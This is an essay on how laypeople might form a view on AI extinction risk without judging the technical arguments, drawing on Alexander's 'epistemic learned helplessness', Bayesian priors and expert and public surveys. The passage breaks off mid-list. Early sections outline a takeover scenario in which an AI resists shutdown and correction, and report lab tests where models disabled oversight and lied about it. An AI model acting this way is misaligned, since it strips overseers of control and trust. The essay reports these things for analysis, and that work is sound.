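# What a layperson falls back on after declining to assess arguments about AI risk

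## Declining to assess an argument, and the gap it leaves

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, or a loss of human control about as severe and just as permanent. The term "AI catastrophe" covers both outcomes. The arguments draw on computer science, philosophy and a good deal of conjecture about machines that nobody has built. A layperson here means someone without the training to judge these technical arguments, however educated otherwise. Laypeople may find nothing wrong with an argument and still distrust that impression, since plenty of false arguments look fine to outsiders. They may then decline to assess the argument, which means giving it no weight because they distrust their own ability to judge it.

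A person who declines to assess the arguments about AI risk still has some attitude to the question. When they vote, choose a career or decide what to worry about, they act as if AI catastrophe were likely, unlikely or not worth considering. Their fallback is the attitude they hold, or merely act on, after setting the arguments aside. Unlike an ordinary conclusion, it has no argument about AI to support it.

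### The arguments in question

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI might cause extinction. In the first, malicious people use AI to make weapons such as engineered pathogens, or an accident does comparable damage. The second is more prominent in the literature. It is difficult to tell an AI system exactly what people want, so its goals may differ from those its makers intended. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so the system would tend to resist anyone who tried to switch it off or correct it. If it could also improve its own intelligence, it might soon surpass its makers, who could then no longer overcome its resistance.

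*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement among experts: some consider human extinction from AI plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A December 2025 Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, whether a system with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A layperson can understand all of this and still have very little means of telling which side is right.

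### Alexander and the pseudohistorians

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave a name to the habit of declining to assess arguments. He published the essay on LiveJournal and reposted it, slightly edited, on his later blog Slate Star Codex in 2019. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to mean giving up after repeatedly failing to control what happens to you, and Alexander applied the term to belief.

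Alexander starts from a friend's complaint that many people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, which means accepting a conclusion, however unpopular or inconvenient, once someone has given a valid argument for it. He agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that spreading the skill would be terrible.

His main evidence is his own reading. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and found it so obviously correct that he could hardly bring himself to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and could not believe he had been so dumb. The replies to the rebuttals made him feel silly for ever having doubted Velikovsky, and so on for several more rounds. He got out of this cycle by sampling other writers of the same type, not by reading more about the same dispute. Each presented seemingly insurmountable evidence, but their theories were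 mutually exclusive. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, for instance, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit.

At least some of the theories had to be false, yet all of them had seemed practically proven to him. So his being convinced by an argument about ancient history was no evidence that it was right. He describes himself as "just gullible in the field of ancient history". If someone now insists on telling him that the Early Bronze Age was quite different from what historians believe, he will say that the argument makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind.

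This reasoning is attractive because it requires no knowledge of the Bronze Age. Alexander could tell that his judgement had failed because he had found contradictory theories persuasive, and they cannot all be true. But this check requires several incompatible arguments that all persuade the same reader. Someone who has read a single book about AI catastrophe and found it persuasive has not carried out the check, while someone who has read the best case on each side and found each unanswerable in turn has come much closer.

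Alexander also limits the policy in his own case. He trusts his reasoning about most things, except "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". But he thinks 99% of other people would be wrong to take ideas seriously 99% of the time. He admits that people who never develop the habit of declining to assess arguments, though likelier to become terrorists or homeopaths, are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is false.

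His examples do not include AI catastrophe, though it might easily become one. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, dismisses "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". Alexander later quoted and criticised the passage in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*.

### The arithmetic of ignoring an argument

In a parenthesis, Alexander calls his policy "the correct Bayesian action". If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then the convincingness of an argument is no evidence either way, and he should stick with his prior. A prior is the credence a person had before taking a given argument into account, and a credence is how likely they take something to be, as a probability from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule tells a person how to revise a credence when evidence comes in. In its odds form, which appears in the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule*, it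 reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a credence of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader sees a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 49. The reader then takes as evidence the fact that an argument for this claim sounds convincing. If the argument is ten times more likely to sound convincing if its conclusion is true than if it is false, the odds rise to 10 to 49, a probability of 10/59, or about 17%. If it is equally likely to sound convincing either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 2%.

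So Alexander's conclusion follows mathematically from his premise. But by the same reasoning, a reader who started at 20% would stay at 20%, and a reader who had never had any credence would have nothing to multiply, because declining to assess an argument doesn't supply a starting point. Readers of the forum LessWrong discussed the essay under the title *Epistemic learned helplessness*, by Yvain, a pseudonym of Alexander's. One of them accepted the Bayesian remark but called it "just a restatement of your ignorance of a topic".

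A likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is also a strong assumption. Someone who is only slightly better than useless at judging such arguments, with a ratio of 1.5, should still move from 2% to about 3%. One commenter under Alexander's original post, celandine13, thought that educated people can do much better, and gave AI as her example. She had been confused about it, so she read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who were AI researchers, and ended up with a picture she considered more or less accurate, although she had never properly learned mathematical logic. In unfamiliar fields, she wrote, she could at least tell that a claim resting on five separate hypotheses is less likely than a claim resting on one. Another commenter answered that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as self-aware and confident, and who thought global warming was a hoax. Neither anecdote is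 much evidence of how often such self-taught judgements are correct.

The writer Gwern Branwen raised a different difficulty in the same comments. If half of a person's beliefs were false but 90% of the arguments they heard were true, they would improve their beliefs by accepting everything they heard, even if the false arguments sounded exactly as convincing as the true ones. Someone replied that it would be hard to end up with 50% false beliefs in such an environment. The numbers are fanciful, but I take from the example only the general point that the fact that somebody is making an argument can be evidence, regardless of how the argument sounds. To use that evidence, a layperson would need some idea of how often arguments of this sort, from people of this sort, turn out to be right.

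Experiments give some support to the premise that falsehood can be as convincing as truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had them discuss it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment, with 1,092 participants and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these two shifts could have been due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theories slightly stronger than the arguments against them.

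Two of the results fit Alexander's premise less well. When the chatbot argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. And when the researchers told it to use only accurate claims, its effect when promoting the theories dropped to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them stayed at about 11. So promoting the theories was about as persuasive as debunking them mainly when the chatbot could make things up. It is hard to say which condition is closer to the debate about AI. The people who warn of catastrophe mostly seem to mean what they say, but much of their case concerns future systems and is hard to fact-check.

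### Not listening, not weighing, and waiting

Declining to assess an argument is different from disagreeing with it. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Mitchell has judged a step in the argument and rejected it. A person who declines makes no such judgement, and there is more than one way to decline.

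Some people never listen to arguments about AI risk. This saves time and prevents a clever speaker from persuading them, but it also leaves them unable to recognise news that bears on the argument. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which AI models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Someone who never listened would hear only an odd story about software, because they wouldn't know that resistance to correction is a step in the case for catastrophe. Knowing this would let them see why the observation might matter, and they could give weight to it without giving any to the argument.

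Listening to the argument and then giving it no weight avoids that problem, but not everyone can do this. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Yvain's essay wrote that they have no choice but to believe a valid argument once they understand it. In a study by Costello and colleagues, participants moved by more than ten points, on average, after a single conversation with a machine.

Postponing judgement differs from declining to assess an argument, because the person still intends to assess it. Chris Hallquist, another commenter on Alexander's LiveJournal post, said that when he reads one side and has no time for the replies, he finds it easy to suspend judgement. For an interesting claim that was not obvious nonsense, celandine13 would check Wikipedia and read one scholarly paper, then read several more and ask experts if still uncertain and interested. People who postpone judgement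 still need some attitude towards the claim in the meantime, and if they never do the reading, that attitude becomes permanent.

### Three fallbacks that look like one

Alexander gives three different answers about what he falls back on. In the parenthesis about Bayes, he sticks with his prior. In the passage about Velikovsky, he accepts the ideas of "the prestigious people with professorships in Archaeology". When he discusses the average uneducated person, he approvingly describes someone who never lets anybody convince them of a belief that sounds "weird".

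In ancient history it matters little which of these he means, because they all lead to the same answer. Most readers presumably thought it unlikely that Venus was once a comet before they opened a book on the subject, the professors reject the idea, and it sounds weird. With AI the answers can differ, and people who reach different conclusions could all say that they were following his advice. One person may have grown up on films about murderous machines and put catastrophe at 20% before hearing any argument for it. Another may ask what the professors think and discover that they disagree. Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, object to this kind of reliance in any case, because they hold that uncritical deference to authority is irrational. A third person may reject the whole idea because it sounds like science fiction, although how it sounds will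 depend on the company they keep. Alexander remarks that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is what sounds weird.

Even his description of his own policy is inconsistent. If he sticks with a prior of 2%, he still thinks there is a one in fifty chance that the unorthodox historian is right. Yet he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" of this, which is a credence of zero or close to it. Rounding 2% down to zero harms nobody when the theory is about the Bronze Age, but for an event that might kill everyone, it could decide whether a person supports any precautions at all.

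The LiveJournal version contains a passage, missing from the repost, about doubting the authorities themselves. *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book critical of mainstream thinking on nutrition, had presented a strong case that the medical establishment can be very wrong. Alexander found this terrifying because he had no good standard for deciding whether to dismiss the book as another Velikovsky or to stop trusting the establishment. He explained in the comments that creationism had never troubled him this way because his prior so heavily favoured evolution that even a skilful creationist argument struck him only as skilful sophistry. Where he was less certain of the consensus, he had no such prior to rely on. Declining to assess an argument is comfortable when one already has a firm belief to fall back on, and few laypeople have one that firm about the future of AI.

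### Five candidates

A layperson might plausibly have five fallbacks on AI catastrophe. Three are Alexander's answers, and he does not mention the other two.

- **Prior belief:** the person keeps whatever credence they had before they met the argument.
- **No opinion:** the person suspends judgement, neither believing nor disbelieving that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is not the same as giving it a credence of one half.
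- **Things continuing as they are:** the person makes a status-quo presumption, assuming that the future will resemble the recent past unless someone shows otherwise.
- **What most people seem to think:** the person goes along with the perceived mainstream, meaning what they take most people, or most respectable people, to believe, whether or not those people do believe it.
- **Surveys of experts:** the person looks for a poll of those who study AI and adopts something like its typical answer, which is as near as one can get to asking the professors when the professors disagree.

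## Falling back on one's prior belief

Sticking with one's prior, as Alexander says he does, is a less simple fallback than it sounds, because "prior" can mean the credence a person had before hearing any argument about AI catastrophe, the credence they have today, or the credence a reasonable person would start from. A layperson might have no idea what they originally thought about AI, put the chance of catastrophe at 10% today, and suspect that a reasonable person would have started at 1%.

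### The credence from before the arguments

Most people cannot identify a time when they had a view about AI catastrophe but had not yet heard any argument for it. They may have seen *The Terminator* as teenagers and later heard part of a podcast on the subject. The film presents one step of the case for catastrophe, without arguing for it, by showing a machine that fights back when people try to turn it off. Some headlines report real evidence, such as a laboratory test in which a model disabled its oversight, while others report only someone's opinion. To discard the arguments and keep the evidence, a person would have to remember which was which.

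Going back to an even earlier belief does not help. A child who has never wondered whether machines might wipe out humanity has no credence about it, which is different from thinking it 2% or 0% likely.

In principle, people can use Bayes' rule to recover their prior odds by dividing their current odds by the likelihood ratio of everything they have absorbed since. Suppose someone now sees a 10% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. If films, headlines and arguments have multiplied their odds by five, they started at 1 to 45, or about 2%. If the same influences only doubled their odds, they started at 1 to 18, or about 5%. People would need to know how far each influence had moved them to do this calculation, and hardly anyone keeps track of that.

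*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) recorded the estimates of 89 people before and after the event. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The audience chose to come, and Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so I would not expect the same shifts in the general public. A newcomer who later decided not to trust their own judgement of such arguments could look up their old credence on the questionnaire, but most people have no such record.

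### The credence one has today

A person's current credence should be easier to find, and it serves as the prior in Bayes' rule when a new argument arrives. But earlier arguments have already shaped it, so sticking with it preserves whatever the person happened to believe when they adopted the policy. If Alexander had sworn off ancient history on the day he finished *Ages in Chaos*, he would have remained a follower of Velikovsky, but if he had waited until he had read the first rebuttals, he would have remained a sceptic.

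The same could happen with AI. One person might give up on assessing the arguments just after reading a book by a pessimist, and another just after reading a newspaper column that made fun of such pessimism. They would keep very different credences, and each could truthfully claim to be sticking with a prior.

All this assumes that people today have a credence about AI catastrophe. When researchers ask for one, the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

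### A tournament and 912 graduates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, the tournament included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments.

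Participants first made their forecasts in private. They then joined teams on an online platform, explained their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would forecast, because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades.

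The median AI expert's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the median superforecaster's fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the final medians were 6% for experts across all the fields and 1% for superforecasters. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, advised against making much of the narrowing on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially moved the other in four months of discussion.

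The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers of the institute's announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Alongside the tournament, the institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. Both professional groups clearly beat the graduates on the near-term forecasts, which the institute later scored. For the period to 2100, the graduates' median forecast was 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger's first thought was that the institute could have just asked random people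 on the internet. Despite the graduates' weaker near-term results, 2% looks like a sensible prior for a layperson to fall back on.

The institute then gave the same graduates a different version of the question. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming US president (about 1 in 10 million). It asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

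Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI had shrunk by a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to fewer than 300. A government would spend enormous sums on prevention if it took the larger figure seriously, but probably nothing if it accepted the smaller one.

### What could explain the drop

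Asking for percentages may have pushed the original answers up. People mostly see fairly large percentages, such as the chance of rain or of a candidate winning, and someone who thinks in whole percentages can't give an answer between zero and 1%. Karger suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He retells a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction. When the interviewer asked whether that meant a zero chance, she said it wasn't zero, but maybe 15%. If the graduates used percentages that loosely, they wrote 2% to mean "very unlikely", and the later answers were closer to what they meant.

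The examples may equally have pushed the later answers down, because lightning and presidents suggest that the right answer is a very small probability. Karger's team tested this by cutting the rarest events from the list and asking again. Several people chose the rarest event that remained, so their number still came from the list. Karger says they could be badly calibrated, or they could be trying to tell the researchers that the risk is very low.

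The follow-up changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A reader of the institute's announcement proposed testing them separately. Some people would see the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, while others would answer in the "1 in X" form after seeing only common events, such as a 1 in 6 roll of a die or a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. This test still would not measure the effect of asking people the same question twice, which gives them a chance to reconsider.

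Other research confirms that the format of a question can affect answers even without a list of examples, but not that the effect can be this large. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* compared two ways of asking about avalanches in Scotland. In some cases, the average answer was lower when people estimated how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche than when they gave a percentage chance. But people could only answer in whole numbers, so nobody could go from 2% to anything like 1 in 30 million.

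Experts' answers can also depend on how a question is asked. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI researchers either named the year by which an event would reach a given probability or gave its probability by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the answers differed on every prediction question. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on the announcement, expected the "1 in X" format to affect experts and superforecasters less than the public, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but as of Karger's interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the format on either group.

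### Opinions made on the spot

A third possibility is that many of the graduates had no opinion until somebody asked for one. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions several times over four years. Their answers on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business changed erratically. His best explanation was that some people had firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. He said the second group had "non-attitudes".

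John Zaller, another political scientist, gave a less dismissive account in the 1990s. In his view, most people have a jumble of half-formed and conflicting considerations about an issue, and they answer an interviewer based on whichever ones come to mind. The answer is sincere, but a slightly different question would have brought other considerations to mind and led to a different sincere answer.

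Neither of them was writing about AI or probabilities, but Zaller's account fits the graduates fairly well. A person asked for a percentage might think of a film and a worried scientist, and write 2%. If asked again after reading about lightning, the same person might think of freak accidents and write 1 in 30 million. Zaller's account also works together with the other two explanations, because a number in the question can change an answer a lot when the person has no settled opinion.

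However, the graduates may have had an attitude toward the risk without having a specific number in mind. Their median estimate for extinction from AI was two fifths of their median for extinction from all causes in percentages, and half in the "1 in X" form. Both medians were far lower in the "1 in X" form, but the ratio between them hardly changed, as one might expect from people who firmly believe that extinction is unlikely and that AI would be among the likelier causes. Medians from one sample are weak evidence for this. To tell a vague belief from no belief, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question in the same form more than once, as Converse's interviewers did.

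Karger also described a large experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on how to ask about low probabilities. It asks people about events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, so the researchers can check which way of asking gets the most accurate answers. With a few hundred participants so far, some ways of asking were doing better than others, though he did not know whether this would hold up. A good method would help people who have a belief but express it badly, though not people who never had a belief.

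### Americans and Britons

Larger polls of the public have not produced a more definite prior. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and adjusted the results to represent the population. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

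The median is more than seven times the graduates' 2%, for several possible reasons. The graduates answered before ChatGPT's release and were better educated than the average American. The American poll also asked whether people agreed with a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which could have raised their estimates if they read it first. Rethink Priorities warned that the answers might depend heavily on how it posed the question.

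It had some reason to think so. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities had asked 2,444 US adults how likely extinction was within 10 and 50 years, with verbal options instead of percentages. For the ten-year period, 66% chose "not at all likely". The shorter period must explain some of the contrast with June, but I doubt it explains all of it.

A prior of exactly zero is a special problem because, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise it. Someone who really held it could never change their mind, even if AI systems had already begun to seize power. Most of the 13% who answered zero presumably meant that the chance was too small to bother with. A person who falls back on "zero" should at least decide which of the two they mean.

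Few people name AI as an extinction risk unless prompted. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% named AI, far behind climate change at 58%. In 2023, when the polling company YouGov offered a list of possible causes, about 17% picked AI. YouGov's respondents seem to have picked only about two causes each, which should have lowered AI's share, so the higher figure suggests that the list made a difference. Perhaps people had never considered AI but found it plausible once they saw it listed, or perhaps they already had a prior about it and hid it because they thought they would look silly.

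### Where a reasonable person would start

A layperson who has no usable credence of their own might ask what a reasonable person would think before hearing the arguments. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for members of that movement, has explained that this prior belief matters more when a risk is hard to analyse. People who study climate change have models they have good reason to trust and records of the effects of earlier temperature changes. People who study AI catastrophe have loose analogies, abstract arguments built on ambiguous concepts, experiments on systems that may differ greatly from future ones, and the single example of human evolution. Such weak evidence can change a person's belief only to a limited extent, so their conclusion depends mostly on their prior.

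The same contributor noticed that people start with very different priors, often without saying so. Some who are very worried about AI ask what we would expect to see differently if it were *not* going to kill everyone. That question only makes sense if we start with a high credence, perhaps not far from 50%, and need evidence to lower it. Others, including the contributor, start with a low credence and wait for someone to persuade them to raise it.

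Suppose people with different priors hear an argument and agree that it deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone who started at 50% goes to 75%, someone who started at 1% goes to about 3%, and someone who started at 1 in 30 million goes to 1 in 10 million. They agree about the argument but still disagree about whether to worry. People who decline to assess the argument have only their prior to go on.

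A later project by Karger's institute suggests that people tend to stay near their initial estimates even when they do weigh the arguments. It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical, who put the risk at around 25% and 0.1% respectively. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgement, came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that might resolve the disagreement, but the best one they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average. Karger thinks the disagreement comes partly from fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The tournament results support this, since participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. A person's prior on AI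 may largely reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is.

The case for a low prior is that people propose far more catastrophes than ever happen. If someone gave a 50% chance to every cause of extinction they heard about, humanity would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten unrelated ones. Starting at 50% for AI therefore makes sense only if something sets AI apart from other proposed dangers, and a layperson who has declined to assess the arguments can't use them to show that AI is different. The rule of assigning 50% to any claim one knows nothing about doesn't help, because it applies equally to the other nine proposals. Past extinctions and past technologies might supply a better starting figure, although people disagree about which of them AI resembles.

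The case for starting higher is partly that AI would be something new. Humanity has never shared the planet with anything more intelligent than itself, so its record of survival tells us less than it would about asteroids. The fact that specialists single out AI, when they could worry about anything, is also some evidence, even for a layperson who ignores their reasons. And very low numbers need a justification of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates a tiny probability of disaster, the figure holds only if the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the reasoning is sound, the full probability is:

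P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The possibility that an estimate is mistaken can easily add more risk than the estimate itself. Suppose a layperson puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1 in 30 million because the idea seems absurd, but allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that this sense is badly mistaken and that the risk is really 1%. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the original figure. Ord and colleagues were discussing scientific calculations, with the Large Hadron Collider as their test case, and a layperson's hunch about AI surely deserves less trust than those calculations.

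Published estimates of the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in the next century range from about 1 in a million to 1 in 300 million, and are based on evidence such as the number of past impacts. A prior of 1 in 30 million for AI is within that range but has no comparable evidence behind it.

The forum contributor suggests something in between. Someone who first hears of a danger that might plausibly threaten human survival can reasonably give it about a 10% chance, while expecting that understanding it better would probably make them less worried. These attitudes are consistent, because if study had a 90% chance of lowering the credence to almost nothing and a 10% chance of raising it close to certainty, the average would still be about 10%. Study does reassure people about many risks, but with AI that reassurance may not come for a long time. People who worry about AI more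 than about climate change could therefore be reasonable now and still turn out to have worried too much.

I find the objections to the extremes more convincing than the argument for any particular number in between. Fifty per cent is far too high as a general response to alarming claims, and 1 in 30 million requires more confidence than any layperson can justify. But a careful person could start at 0.1% or at 10%, and someone who has declined to assess the arguments will stay at whichever number they started with.

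## Falling back on having no opinion

Someone who cannot choose between a prior of 0.1% and one of 10% may refuse to choose and say, "I decline to assess the arguments, so I have no view." They claim less than they would with any other fallback. But people use "no view" to describe several states of mind, some of which commit them to more than others.

### An open question and a tossed coin

The philosopher Jane Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that suspending judgement is an attitude towards a question, not just an absence of belief. Someone who has never thought about AI catastrophe has not suspended judgement on it, because suspending judgement requires considering the question and leaving it open.

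Having no opinion also differs from having a credence of one half. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a credence of one half thinks it as likely as a coin landing heads, and has good reason to be terrified. In *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief*, also from 2013, Friedman argues that suspending judgement doesn't correspond to any particular credence. If it meant a credence of one half, someone who knew nothing about ten unrelated claims and suspended judgement on each would have to give a credence of 1 in 1,024 to the claim that all ten are true. Yet they might reasonably suspend judgement on that claim too. So someone with no view on whether AI catastrophe will happen could think it 1% likely or 40% likely, and these credences could justify very different precautions.

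Some philosophers represent ignorance as a spread of credences. A layperson might say "somewhere between 0.1% and 20%" and refuse to favour any number in between. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would move that spread to between about 0.3% and 43%. But no evidence short of proof would narrow a spread covering every number between 0% and 100%, so a person who adopted it because it seemed the honest way to express total ignorance could never learn from such evidence.

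### Cowen and the printing press

In March 2023, Tyler Cowen's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* made a case for having no opinion about AI catastrophe. Cowen pointed out that when the printing press was new, nobody had any real idea what it would lead to. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also helped spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody foresaw the results of fire or fossil fuels either. He argued that people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, imperfectly, but not the medium-term or long-term ones. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely, and advised against answering the worriers on their own terms.

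Cowen also thinks that arguing at length makes people more pessimistic. His reasoning is that destroying is easier than creating, so a story in which everything blows up is easier to tell than one in which a complicated society holds together. Estimates did rise at the Harvard event, but they fell over the four months of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so arguing at length doesn't always have this effect. Even if Cowen is right, a bias towards pessimism is a reason to lower an estimate by some unknown amount, not to go without one.

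Cowen's practical conclusion was that "we should take the plunge". Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He couldn't work out the strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three possible versions.

### Inventions and successor species

Perhaps Cowen meant that we should start with a very low estimate because things very rarely kill off humanity. On this view, only a strong argument should raise that estimate, and nobody has one about something so uncertain. People do reason like this. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the base rate for human extinction is zero and concludes that estimates of the threat from technology should start there.

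Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People would have no idea what was about to happen, but they wouldn't infer from this that there was nothing to worry about. No such ship has come before, so there is no base rate for what they do, and the same is true of AI more intelligent than humanity, which nobody has built before.

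One can still get a base rate by choosing a reference class, meaning a set of past cases to count. Alexander's first is the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. His second is the dozen or so times a more intelligent species replaced a species of early human. The older species vanished each time, which suggests a risk of about 100%.

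Small samples don't really justify figures that extreme. Laplace's rule of succession, a method for such cases, adds one to the number of occurrences and two to the number of trials. None in a hundred then becomes 1/102, or about 1%, and twelve in twelve becomes 13/14, or about 93%. The perfect record of past inventions is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be around to count an invention that had killed everyone. The successor species are a flawed comparison too, because no early human designed its replacement, a dozen is a generous count, and anthropologists disagree about how far the newcomers caused the disappearances.

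Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* compares AI to nuclear weapons, a different reference class whose history includes false alarms that could have started a war. LessWrong's readers call a dispute over which class to use "reference class tennis". To settle it, a person would have to decide whether advanced AI is more like a tool, a weapon or a rival species, which is much of what the technical arguments are about. A layperson who has declined to assess those arguments therefore can't rely on a base rate instead.

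### One outcome in a hundred

Cowen called AI catastrophe a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". In Alexander's second reading, Cowen is counting outcomes, so if there are a hundred possible outcomes and extinction is only one of them, its chance is 1%. The same method could be applied to the aliens on the starship, who might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or settle on Venus. Adding another hundred harmless motives to a list of a hundred would then halve the estimated danger. The method fails because the possibilities on the list are neither equally likely nor equally detailed.

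Many different stories about the future could end in catastrophe, so the risk can be high even though Cowen is right that any one detailed story is improbable. Imagine a thousand detailed stories about the next century, each with a probability of 0.1%. If two of them end in catastrophe, the risk is 0.2%, and if three hundred do, it is 30%. We can't infer how many end badly from the fact that nobody can pick out the true one.

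### Zero until proven

Alexander's third reading is that people should treat a danger as nonexistent until someone proves it. He compares this to early 2020. By his account, doctors found no studies of whether the new coronavirus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did. There was also no evidence that it didn't. Lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt that a given drug cures cancer, but only because we know that most drugs don't.

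Some of Cowen's other remarks come close to this reading. According to the description of his May 2023 podcast with the economist Russ Roberts, posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), he argues that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to restrict freedom over a risk that is far from certain. This is a defensible view about who has to justify a restriction. But a government that declines to restrict AI hasn't decided that the risk is zero, just as a jury that acquits for lack of proof hasn't decided that the defendant is certainly innocent.

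In an interview from before GPT-4's release, excerpted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said of the catastrophe scenarios, "I just don't see the evidence." His reasons were that AI did not interact with the physical world in the necessary way and did not think. These are judgements about AI, so a layperson who repeats them has taken a side in the technical dispute and can't claim to have no opinion.

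### Are bloxors greeblic?

Alexander's rule for total uncertainty is to answer 50%. A person asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should give that number, and anyone who gives a different one must have some further reason for it.

The rule is a version of what John Maynard Keynes called the principle of indifference, and he described the problem with it in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). If you know nothing about the colour of a book, the rule gives a probability of one half that it is red, one half that it is black, and one half that it is blue. The book can't be more than one of these, so the probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 150%.

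Spreading the probability evenly over a list of exclusive possibilities keeps the total at 100%, but then the answer depends on how one draws up the list. For AI, it might go:

- catastrophe, or no catastrophe: the chance of catastrophe is 1/2;
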